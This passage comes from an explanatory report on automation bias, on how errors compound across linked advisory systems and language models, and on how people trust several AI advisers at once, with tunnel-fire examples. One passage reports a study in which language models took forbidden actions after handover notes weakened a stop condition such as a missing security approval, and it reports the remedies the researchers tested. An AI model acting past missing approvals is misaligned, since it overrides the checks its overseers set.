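It is not clear why. The cadets scored higher on every measure of AI background. The academy teaches them about the technology, and its official theme in the year of the experiment was "The Human and the Machine". However, AI background did not predict errors in the same analysis, though a linear measure could miss a curved relationship like the one in the larger survey. Military training, selection for the academy or practice at identifying aircraft could each have helped.

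The cadets were also volunteers. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half completed the survey. Those who did may have been more interested in the subject or more conscientious than the rest. Kahn and colleagues surveyed them in May 2025, three years after surveying the public, and people had become more exposed to AI tools in that time. Although the rounds were timed, nobody was in danger if a participant got one wrong. The result is encouraging evidence about trained young people doing an exercise, but it can't show how officers would behave in combat.

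### Good records and accountability

Experience with a reliable system can make people less likely to catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found more automation bias errors when an aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely, but the comparison was between steady and changing accuracy. Variation may have kept people alert by showing them failures, whatever the aid's average accuracy.

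A reliable aid can be the better choice even if people rarely catch its errors. In an invented example, one aid makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and its operator catches two. Another makes 100 mistakes in the same number, and its operator catches 70. The first operator looks far more biased, but she lets through eight errors while the second lets through 30. The danger is greatest when a crisis changes conditions, because the aid may then fail much more often while the operator keeps checking as little as before.

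*AI Safety and Automation Bias* gives an example from driving. In 2016, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot and wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Within weeks, a driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had trusted the system too much to steer, watching a film as it drove. He had also trusted its warnings too little, ignoring several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

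Evidence is mixed on whether holding people accountable reduces such inattention. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But assigning accountability made no significant difference to the professional pilots in the 1998 cockpit study, possibly because pilots already feel responsible for their flights and an experimenter can add little to that feeling.

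What people are accountable for also affects whether they accept or check a report. Rogers had a duty to protect his ship, and Fogarty listed the attack on USS *Stark*, an American frigate that an Iraqi aircraft had hit the year before, among the reasons for Rogers's decision. A captain who expects blame for failing to fire has a reason to accept reports of a threat. If Rogers's adviser had been answerable for confirming the altitude before passing it on, the adviser would have had a reason to make the check that could have exposed the mistake. Crowe made a similar recommendation, that a senior officer should confirm or reject important reports as the captain nears the point of firing.

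Training people to doubt machines can also lead them to the wrong decision. A Navy manual from 1991, quoted in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warns that the equipment for reading transponders may malfunction, and tells crews to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. A sailor who follows this rule is appropriately sceptical of the equipment, but his doubt leads him to treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile. The Army, by contrast, preferred to run its Patriot missile system automatically.

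Drills for the tunnel operator should therefore include both wrong recommendations and surprising but correct ones. Her instructors should mark her down for rejecting good advice as well as for following bad advice, and tell her how often the real system errs. If every surprising recommendation in a drill is wrong, she will learn to reject the software whenever it contradicts her camera, which could leave drivers inside a burning tunnel after a lorry crash.

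## How errors combine when advisory systems are linked

Control rooms usually have more than one advisory system. A tunnel operator may have software that detects fires, a language model that summarises emergency calls and a program that recommends an exit. An error in one system can spread to the others or appear to confirm another system's mistake. How this happens depends on the way the organisation has linked the systems.

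In a chain, one system's output is the next one's input. ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system, estimates an earthquake's size within seconds, and the size of the warning area depends on that estimate. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck near Willits, California. Palma (2026) reports in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* that the first estimate was too high, so the warning area stretched as far as Reno, more than 180 miles away. The step that set the area could have worked correctly and still alerted the wrong people, because it relied on that estimate.

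Systems have a common source when they share data, a sensor or an underlying model. In December 2025, ShakeAlert warned people around San Francisco of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. The director of Nevada's seismological laboratory suggested that a faulty power system at one monitoring station was the likely cause, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). If she was right, anyone who checked two apps that relied on ShakeAlert would have seen two false warnings caused by the same fault.

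Parallel advice comes from separate systems that answer the same question, as when satellites and ground radars both detect missiles. In mutual adjustment, systems revise their answers after receiving each other's. For example, two fire services might each run a program that forecasts a wildfire's spread and updates its forecast after receiving the other program's.

These links can occur together, and some are hard to see. Two programs that appear to give parallel advice may read the same heat sensors, so both of the operator's answers come from the same source.

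### What gets lost in a chain

Suppose each stage of a chain passes on a fact correctly 95% of the time. If errors at different stages are unrelated and nothing corrects them, the fact has about an 86% chance (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) of still being correct after three stages, and about a 77% chance after five. If errors in different facts are also unrelated, a report containing ten facts has only about a 21% chance of passing through three stages with every fact correct.

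Real chains can do better, because a later stage may catch an error. A route planner would reject a summary that placed the fire at a nonexistent exit, but it would probably accept one that mixed up the north and south exits.

Researchers have found similar losses when language models pass text to one another. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes experiments, mostly with translation chains, in which longer chains distorted the text more. Stricter instructions and less random wording reduced the distortion but did not remove it. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), researchers reran an earlier experiment in which 15 AI agents passed a message along a line. The message drifted from its original meaning faster when the researchers removed an instruction to be accurate. They measured overall similarity of meaning, which can miss errors that are dangerous in an emergency. For example, changing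 "north" to "south" might barely affect the score but would send drivers into the smoke.

Linked systems can pass on a report but drop the uncertainty in it. Suppose a driver phones to say that he thinks he saw smoke near the north exit, though it might have been steam. A language model summarises this as "caller reports smoke at north exit", and a mapping program turns the summary into a red symbol. The symbol doesn't show that the caller was unsure or that the information comes from a single call. If another program then writes a report from the map, the operator may think she has a second witness.

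Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name this problem in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. They point out that a system may pass on the same answer whether it was nearly undecided or almost certain, and the next system can't tell the difference. Every language model they tested was less overconfident when it also received a signal of the earlier uncertainty. They would like models to pass on part of their internal numerical state, because a single confidence score doesn't show why a model was unsure. That might help another model, but a person can't read such numbers, so the tunnel operator would get more from a note saying "one caller, unsure".

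Warnings are especially vulnerable because a summary can mention a danger without making clear that it is a reason to stop. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models office tasks that included a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval. One model correctly identified the reason, another step produced a handover note, and a further model used the note to decide what to do without seeing the full rules.

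When the note kept the stop condition unchanged, the final model never took a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the notes had weakened or lost the condition, and the final model took a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Notes that deferred responsibility for the problem weakened the condition less often, in 76.7% of cases, but forbidden actions followed more often, in 60.8%. One note still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality.

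Sun and colleagues also tested two remedies on a set of damaged notes that had led to forbidden actions 85.2% of the time. The first added four items to each note: an instruction to stop, what was missing, who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime. This cut the rate to zero. The second told the final model to check its authorisation, which cut the rate to 1.6% but left the notes damaged, so they would have misled anyone else who relied on them.

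The researchers chose conditions likely to weaken the notes, and under the final model's basic instructions, a caveat alone was not a reason to stop, so the high failure rates don't predict how often a control room would lose a warning. The comparison between damaged and repaired notes is still convincing because the task and the final model stayed the same.

### One alarm, two alarms and a copy

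Not knowing where reports came from matters most when two of them agree. In 100,000 checks on quiet nights, the tunnel's alarm sounds for 95 fires and gives 1,998 false alarms, so the chance of fire after a single alarm is 4.5%.

Suppose there is a second alarm with the same accuracy. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first, it will sound in 95% of the 95 real cases and 2% of the 1,998 false ones. That leaves about 90 real cases and 40 false ones, so the chance of a fire when both alarms sound is 90 ÷ 130, or about 69%.

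If the second alarm simply repeats the first, it sounds in all 2,093 cases, and the chance of a fire stays at 4.5%. If it copies the first alarm half the time and operates independently otherwise, it will confirm 97.5% of real alarms (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) and 51% of false ones (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02). Both alarms then sound in about 93 real cases and 1,019 false ones, so the chance of a fire is about 8%.

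| How often the second alarm copies the first | Chance of fire when both sound | The same, after a clear camera picture |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 69% | 18% |
| One time in ten | 28% | 4% |
| Half the time | 8% | 0.9% |
| Always | 4.5% | 0.5% |

As before, a clear picture is ten times more likely when there is no fire, and she should evacuate if the chance of fire is above about 2%. If the two alarms are independent, she should evacuate the tunnel even though the camera shows clean air, but if one copies the other, she should keep it open. The screens look identical in both cases, so she can't choose correctly without knowing how the alarms are connected.

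An operator who counts a copied alarm as confirmation uses the same evidence twice, and will think the chance of a fire is 69% when it is 4.5%. Even a little copying matters, because the second alarm is useful mainly because it usually stays silent when the first is wrong. If it copies the first alarm one time in ten, it confirms 11.8% of false alarms instead of 2%.

When one alarm sometimes copies another, disagreement between them is more informative than agreement. If the second alarm stays silent while the first sounds, it cannot have been copying at that moment. Its silence is therefore as informative as an independent alarm's, and lowers the chance of a fire to about 0.2%.

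When linked programs adjust their answers to match one another, these useful disagreements disappear. Suppose three programs each identify the safe exit 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated. With two possible exits, all three will agree in 52% of incidents and be right in 98.5% of those. If two of them always copy the third, they will agree every time but be right in only 80% of incidents. Adjustment can also help, since all three will be right in about 90% of incidents if they switch to the majority's answer. But the operator will then see three matching recommendations whether the original vote was 3–0 or 2–1, so she should also be able to see the original answers.

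Further discussion among systems cannot supply a missing fact. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models had to determine the state of invented records, such as warehouse dispatches, from three earlier reports that might be wrong. The researchers had assigned the true values at random, so the models could not recover them by reasoning. Only a separate step that read the original record could bring in new information. In the tunnel case, the equivalent step is for someone to look at the camera.

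### Language models that share mistakes

Two language models can make the same mistake even when neither receives the other's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second set, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies.

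Some of this agreement arises because one wrong answer to a question often looks more plausible than the others. In an emergency, a misleading clue, such as a transponder code that suggests a fighter jet, could cause several models to make the same mistake, so consulting a second model may not reveal the error.

Tests on newer models point the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models acting as judges that decide which of two answers is better. They converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

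effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges. The effective number is n if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 1 if they always err together (ρ = 1). For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, ρ was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges.

Each of these judges was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. If two judges were each wrong in 8% of cases and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong in about 5% of cases, so when one judge was wrong, another was wrong too roughly 60% of the time. On a second set of questions, about safety, a majority vote of the three judges scored 68%, below their average individual score of 71%.

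The same researchers made ten judges from five smaller models by prompting each model in two ways. These ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, with a correlation of only 0.21. The smaller models were right only about 63% of the time, so their low correlation does not make them safer. Even if their errors were unrelated, any two of them would both be wrong in about 14% of cases. The larger models share a greater proportion of their errors but make far fewer errors overall.

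In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far a unanimous verdict can be trusted. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Together, the models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 pairs and were right on 90.9% of these, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

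The problem also appears on law exams, which have clearer answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to tell which model was right.

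Buying advisory systems from different suppliers may do little to reduce shared errors. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports that pairs of models with different origins agreed on their errors 43.9% of the time, and related pairs 42.0%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated numerical estimates from one model varied almost independently around that model's average for the question. Averaging them therefore removes the scatter but not the error in the average itself. Different models largely shared that error, with a correlation of 0.83 across pairs of models, or about 0.65 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme values.

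A second model can still help. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement among different models can improve accuracy, but only as far as their errors differ. All these figures come from exams, estimates and judgements of text, so a control room can't use them to predict how often its own models will fail together in a fire. To estimate that, it would have to test the models on the same past incidents and count the cases they all got wrong.

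### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The familiar worry is that they will all fail together when conditions change. If ten tunnels use the same software and it can't recognise smoke from burning electric cars, all ten are at risk of missing these fires. Over the years, they might miss no more fires than they would with ten different programs, but more of the missed fires would happen close together, when the emergency services could least cope.

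Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can also lower the quality of decisions in ordinary conditions. In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can either rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

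The proof assumes two conditions on how rankings go wrong. However good the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would do better to use, whatever the other does. Yet the two firms together would hire better people if both ignored it. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas if each uses its own ranking, the second firm judges the remaining candidates independently and may spot someone the other firm underrated.

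The same could happen to two rescue teams choosing among three collapsed buildings. Suppose shared software identifies the building with the most survivors 58.5% of the time, while each team alone does so 57.1% of the time. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. Under that model, the teams will leave the building with the most survivors unsearched in 13.5% of cases if they both follow the software, but in 11.6% if they rank the buildings independently.

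Sharing an algorithm can lead firms to make worse hires overall, but the loss is often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the shared algorithm reduced the total value of the people hired by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. They also found cases in which sharing an algorithm made no difference, and one in which a firm did better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in that market.

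Better accuracy can outweigh the harm from shared errors. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank real résumés. Among the markets that used language models, firms hired the weakest candidates when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They hired the best when each used one of the latest models, even though those models shared more errors than a random selection did.

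These results apply to choices in which one decision-maker's pick is no longer available to the next, not to yes-or-no questions such as whether a tunnel is on fire. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) extends the worry about monoculture to military command, arguing that common AI designs make novelty and deception harder to recognise. The correlated errors of language models make this plausible, but they don't establish whether officers using different models would notice more.

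### Accidents that no single part causes

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some accidents come from the way a system's parts interact rather than from any single part. He thought such accidents were unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one step triggers the next so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. He called them "normal accidents" because they follow from the nature of the system.

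Linked advisory systems could endanger people in a tunnel fire even if every program works as its designers intended. For example, a maintenance crew has disconnected the northern sensors, as scheduled, when a lorry catches fire in the middle of the tunnel. The alarm reports heat at the nearest working sensor, which is to the south. The ventilation software is designed to blow smoke away from the reported fire towards the emptier end, so it sends the smoke north. The route software detects no heat in the north and recommends the north exit, which sends people into the smoke. Testing each program separately might never reveal this danger.

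Making the fans wait for the operator's approval would loosen the coupling and give her time to check the cameras, but smoke would gather around the drivers while she checked. Adding another safety system might help, but it would create new interactions for the designers to anticipate.

Other researchers replied to Perrow by pointing to organisations that run complex and dangerous operations with very few disasters, including air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers. Their record weakens the case against any linking of systems, because the links may prevent more accidents than they cause. It doesn't refute Perrow, since an unavoidable accident can still be rare.

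Redundancy, the use of spare or duplicate systems, shows most clearly how errors combine. One tunnel alarm misses 5% of fires and sounds falsely in 2% of checks without a fire. If the operator acts when either of two such alarms sounds, and their errors are independent, she will miss only 0.25% of fires, but the false alarm rate will rise to about 4%. If the second alarm copies the first, she will still miss 5% of fires.

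Standardisation can also prevent errors. The four items that Sun and colleagues added to damaged notes worked like a standard form, which makes it harder to leave the instruction to stop out of a handover. Systems can use the same form without sharing a sensor or a model. The tunnel's second alarm could report in the same format as the first while detecting smoke instead of heat, with its own wiring and power supply.

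## How people judge several advisers at once

When a tunnel operator has several advisory systems, one system's failure can change her opinion of the others. Suppose the carbon monoxide alarm has sounded needlessly three times this month, and tonight the heat alarm goes off. Her trust is what psychologists call component-specific if she judges the heat alarm by its own record, and system-wide if she treats the alarms as one unit and doubts them all.

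System-wide trust can lead a person to trust some aids too little and others too much. Suppose one of her four aids is right 70% of the time and the other three are always right. If she credits each with the average of 92.5%, she will trust the three good aids slightly too little and the faulty one far too much.

Doubting every aid after one errs is reasonable if the aids may share a fault. In an invented example, a heat alarm and a carbon monoxide alarm run on one power supply, which has a 5% chance of being defective. Each alarm errs in 30% of checks if the supply is defective and in 2% if it is sound. At first, a user should expect the heat alarm to err in 3.4% of checks. After the carbon monoxide alarm makes a mistake, the chance that the supply is defective rises to 44%, and the user should expect the heat alarm to err in about 14% of checks. If the alarms had nothing in common, a mistake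 by one would be no reason to doubt the other.

### One faulty aid among several

Most research on system-wide trust uses simulated flying and simple automation, not AI. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to track a moving target, as if flying a drone, while watching two gauges, each with its own automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to form one overall estimate and apply it to both. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, describe the version that Keller and Rice published in 2010, in which the aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time and an unreliable aid reduced trust in a reliable one.

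With only two gauges, one faulty aid is half the system, so people might understandably doubt both. Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, only one of them with a faulty aid, and dropped the tracking task so that participants could concentrate on the gauges. Distrust still spread from the faulty aid to the others. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) may report the same experiment. Its aids were right either 70% or 100% of the time. Information and feedback about the aids improved performance, but how often participants agreed with each aid still depended largely on the system as a whole.

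Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right, but Rice and colleagues report that people still grouped them together. If people had simply averaged the aids' reliability, they would have rated each at about 96%, which gives little reason to neglect the good ones. If the faulty aid lowered trust in the others enough to matter in practice, people were probably giving failures more weight than successes.

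*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) describes an eight-gauge experiment, apparently the same one, in which the faulty aid either gave false alarms or missed failures. Both kinds of error reduced trust in the seven perfect aids, but false alarms reduced it more. They caused larger drops both in compliance with the other aids' warnings and in reliance on those aids when they gave no warning.

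The effect on reliance is surprising because only a missed failure is a direct reason to stop relying on silence. One possible explanation is that people notice false alarms more than misses. If the tunnel's carbon monoxide alarm sounds for no reason, the operator has to deal with it, but she may never learn about a small leak that it missed. After several false alarms, she might check her cameras more often while the heat alarm is quiet, but the only clear harm is that she might also respond more slowly when it sounds.

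Later researchers found system-wide trust in tasks closer to real operations. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had participants supervise four drones whose software labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. Tyler Shaw (2022) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*. The 161 students who took part could look at a photograph of each vehicle for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the software's label without looking. For some of them, one drone's labels were right only 70% of the time. Half the students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response.

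Students without this information rated all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often, even when one was faulty. Students who had it rated the faulty drone clearly lower. But according to Walliser and colleagues, they also trusted the three perfect drones less and spent more time checking them, even though they could identify the faulty one. Shaw adds that trust ratings that better matched the drones' reliability did not lead to better performance.

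In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two drones and managed a collision-avoidance aid at the same time. When one drone had low reliability, participants trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. The data on use are helpful because many of the other results rely on ratings.

Surveys suggest that distrust can spread from a faulty device to people. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, asked 392 people in the United States and India to imagine a flight on which the automation released the oxygen masks by mistake. Participants then had less trust in the aircraft's other devices, the pilots, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. Rice and colleagues found a similar loss of trust in other devices using the same story and another about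 a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. Of the dozen or so personal characteristics they examined, only how negatively participants felt about automation failing predicted how much trust they lost.

These people may have been right to doubt the other devices, since they had no information about them and an aircraft with faulty masks may be badly maintained. That could also justify doubting the maintenance manager, but hardly the flight attendants. The gauge experiments are better evidence of error, because participants could see that the other aids were performing perfectly.

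### When people keep aids apart

Distrust of one automated system doesn't always spread to others. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews two early studies by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automated subsystems. When one subsystem began to fail, participants lost trust in it but not in the other two.

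Making the aids look different doesn't seem to be enough to stop distrust spreading between them. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues (2018), in which some participants supervised four matching drones and others supervised four that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Distrust spread in both groups. The participants could presumably tell the drones apart but still thought of them as four examples of the same thing.

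Lopez and colleagues had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. For half the students, one assistant controlled every room. For the rest, each room had its own assistant with a different voice. All the lights worked for the first 12 trials, but the living-room system failed 40% of the time over the next 48. After each stage, students rated their trust in each room's system from 0 to 100.

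| Average trust, before and after the living-room failures | One voice | Four voices |
|---|---|---|
| Living room | 47, then 21 | 45, then 24 |
| Bedroom | 45, then 68 | 46, then 42 |
| Kitchen | 46, then 65 | 45, then 43 |
| Dining room | 46, then 63 | 44, then 41 |

Students who heard four voices lost trust only in the faulty system, which fits component-specific trust. Among students who heard one voice, trust in the other three systems also changed, so Lopez and colleagues classify the result as system-wide trust, even though that trust rose rather than fell. It may have risen because the reliable systems looked better next to the faulty one. The one-voice group also judged those three systems more accurately. All three had worked every time, yet the four-voice group gave them an average rating of only about 42. Giving each aid its own voice therefore doesn't guarantee that people judge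 each one well.

The number of voices also made no significant difference to how often students used the systems. The students could easily set the lights themselves, and nothing happened if a room was too dark, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would act in an emergency.

Giving the aids different jobs may help more. In *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies* (Atchley, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, participants supervised three automated tasks that differed in appearance and function. When the task involving animals became less reliable, trust fell for that task only, and attempts to repair it failed. Atchley reports that coding problems in another task, which used dials, compromised the findings, so the result only weakly supports the idea that distrust spreads mainly between similar aids.

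Time and workload might explain some of the disagreement. Lee and Moray's participants used their plant over several days, while most participants in the later studies had less than an hour's experience. Lopez and colleagues note that experiments finding system-wide trust often had deadlines, a difficult main task or a second task. People with no attention to spare may find it easier to keep one opinion about all their aids than four or eight separate ones. If so, distrust is most likely to spread from one aid to the others in an emergency. Nobody has established this, because the studies also differed in the aids, the participants and the consequences of failure.

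An organisation can't simply choose to have its operators trust each component separately, because the components may depend on each other. If the fire alarm and the route planner use the same heat sensors, the operator should doubt both when a sensor fails, but giving them separate names and voices would hide the connection. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a plant that is safe only while every subsystem works, where an operator should stop using all of them as soon as one becomes unreliable.

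### Whether a good record spreads

All these experiments concern the effects of a faulty aid. They don't show whether one aid's good record leads people to trust another that nobody has tested. Such misplaced trust would be the more dangerous mistake in a tunnel where the heat alarm has worked for ten years and the owner has just bought a language model from the same supplier.

In the drone experiment's pooled ratings, students who had no accuracy information rated the faulty drone about the same as the perfect ones. The good drones may have protected its reputation, or the students may not have noticed its errors. In the smart home, trust in the working systems rose because another failed, which is a contrast effect rather than a reward for good performance.

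A direct test would give people an aid that performs well, then introduce a second aid with no record, and compare their trust in the second with that of people who had never used the first. It should also have the second aid sometimes give wrong advice and count how often people follow that advice. The test could vary the supplier's name separately from the aid's function. An operator might reasonably expect a second heat alarm from the same factory to be well made, but the first alarm's record is little evidence about a program that summarises telephone calls.

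### Second opinions

Another adviser may help the operator notice a mistake, but it may also make her doubt good advice. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) examined both effects in *Does More Advice Help?* by asking online workers whether film reviews were positive or negative. In their first experiment, 428 participants judged the same 20 reviews with the help of an AI model, which classified 15 of them correctly. Some participants also saw the judgment of another worker, who had read the review without seeing the AI's answer.

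Second opinions made participants less likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Participants also took longer to decide and were more confident in their correct answers.

These results depend on how often the AI was right. Suppose second opinions make people 15 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong answer. Over five wrong answers, that prevents an average of 0.75 mistakes per person. But if second opinions also make people five points more likely to reject a right answer, they add 0.75 mistakes over the 15 right answers, and the benefit disappears. When the first adviser is more reliable, a smaller increase in rejected right answers is enough to cancel the benefit.

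Some of the second opinions were also poor. Lu and colleagues sorted the other workers into groups that agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% and 30% of the time. Workers in the 30% group disagreed with the AI on an average of 14 of the 20 reviews, although it was wrong on only five. On average, they must have been wrong on at least nine, so their accuracy was at most 55%. Over-reliance fell most with this group, but an adviser that contradicted a tunnel's fire alarm almost at random could reduce the operator's over-reliance in the same way.

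A more serious concern is that few participants can have read the reviews in full. The median participant finished the experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words. The experiment therefore seems to show mainly how people combine advice when they have little evidence of their own. People in a rushed control room may be in a similar position, although the participants in this experiment chose to hurry.

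The source of the second opinion mattered less than its content. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues told 516 participants that the second opinion came either from other people or from a different AI model, and the results were similar. In a third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for another opinion may already be more careful, so the improvement may not come from having the option.

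### Panels of AI advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) examines how people respond when all the advisers are AIs. The 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each made 50 predictions. Depending on their group, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants gave a first answer, saw recommendations with short explanations from one, three or five AIs, then gave a final answer. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of cases, while participants' first answers were right in 64%.

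In two of the tasks, three advisers were better than one. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. Predictions about reoffending did not improve significantly, and five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

This may be partly because the advisers were so alike. They were all decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of questions, and Tsuchiya and Baba had trained them on the same 500 cases. If their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. The more errors they share, the less the fourth and fifth can add to the vote's accuracy.

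How much the advisers agreed affected people more than how many advisers there were. This table shows what participants did when their first answer differed from the majority answer of a three-AI panel.

| | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
| *Switched to the majority's right answer* | | |
| Income | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% |
| *Gave up a right answer for the majority's wrong one* | | |
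| Income | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% |

A single dissenting AI roughly halved the rate at which people abandoned a correct answer. Because each question had only two answers, the dissenter always agreed with the participant's first answer, so it both supported the participant and showed that the answer was in doubt. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, which Tsuchiya and Baba cite, people went along with a unanimous group of human peers on an obviously wrong answer in 37% of trials. The AI panels persuaded people more often, but on much harder questions, where changing one's mind is easier to justify.

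Dissent within the panel also made people reject good advice. Participants who had first disagreed with the majority ended up right in 53% to 57% of cases when the panel was unanimous, and 47% to 51% when it was split. Unanimity therefore increased deference without clearly making decisions worse. The danger is that people cannot tell from the screen whether a unanimous panel is right.

With five advisers, a 4–1 split improved participants' accuracy in all three tasks, but a 3–2 split did not improve it in any. There is a simple standard for how much such votes ought to count. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, their errors are unrelated and both answers are equally likely beforehand, then

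odds that the majority is right = (0.7 ÷ 0.3)<sup>m</sup>

where m is the number of votes for the majority minus the number against. A 3–2 vote has a margin of one, so it is worth the same as one adviser and is right 70% of the time. Votes of 4–1 and 3–0 both have a margin of three and are right about 93% of the time. An operator who sees five recommendations split 3–2 has to read five explanations to learn as much as one would have told her.

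Agreement among AIs can also create social pressure. One participant in the reoffending task wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring". Among people who saw five AIs in that task, those who felt more pressure also switched more often (correlation 0.42). But Tsuchiya and Baba tested 18 such correlations and only three were significant, so this one could be due to chance. In a second study, giving the AIs a more human manner did not increase conformity on average.

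*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) tests more directly what happens when additional advisers add no information. Participants discussed an issue with one or more AI agents, and the content was the same regardless of the number of agents. Participants felt more social influence from groups of agents than from a single agent, particularly pressure to agree with the majority, and younger participants were more susceptible. In terms of the earlier calculation with two tunnel alarms, the added agents were copies and should have carried no extra weight. However, the study concerned opinions, and people may resist pressure more when a question has a right answer.

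Neither study shows whether people discount advisers they know are built on the same model. Tsuchiya and Baba varied the size of the panel, how much the advisers agreed and their manner, but not what participants knew about the AIs' common training. A suitable experiment would show all participants the same three matching recommendations and tell only half the participants that one model had produced all three. If both groups followed the advice equally often, labelling the source would not be enough to make people discount the repeated advice, and the control room might do better to show the operator one recommendation instead of three.

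### The Überlingen collision

In the experiments so far, one person chooses between advisers. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft crews over southern Germany received conflicting advice, and the safety of each depended on what the other did. A Russian Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen. Both carried TCAS, an automatic collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. When two aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

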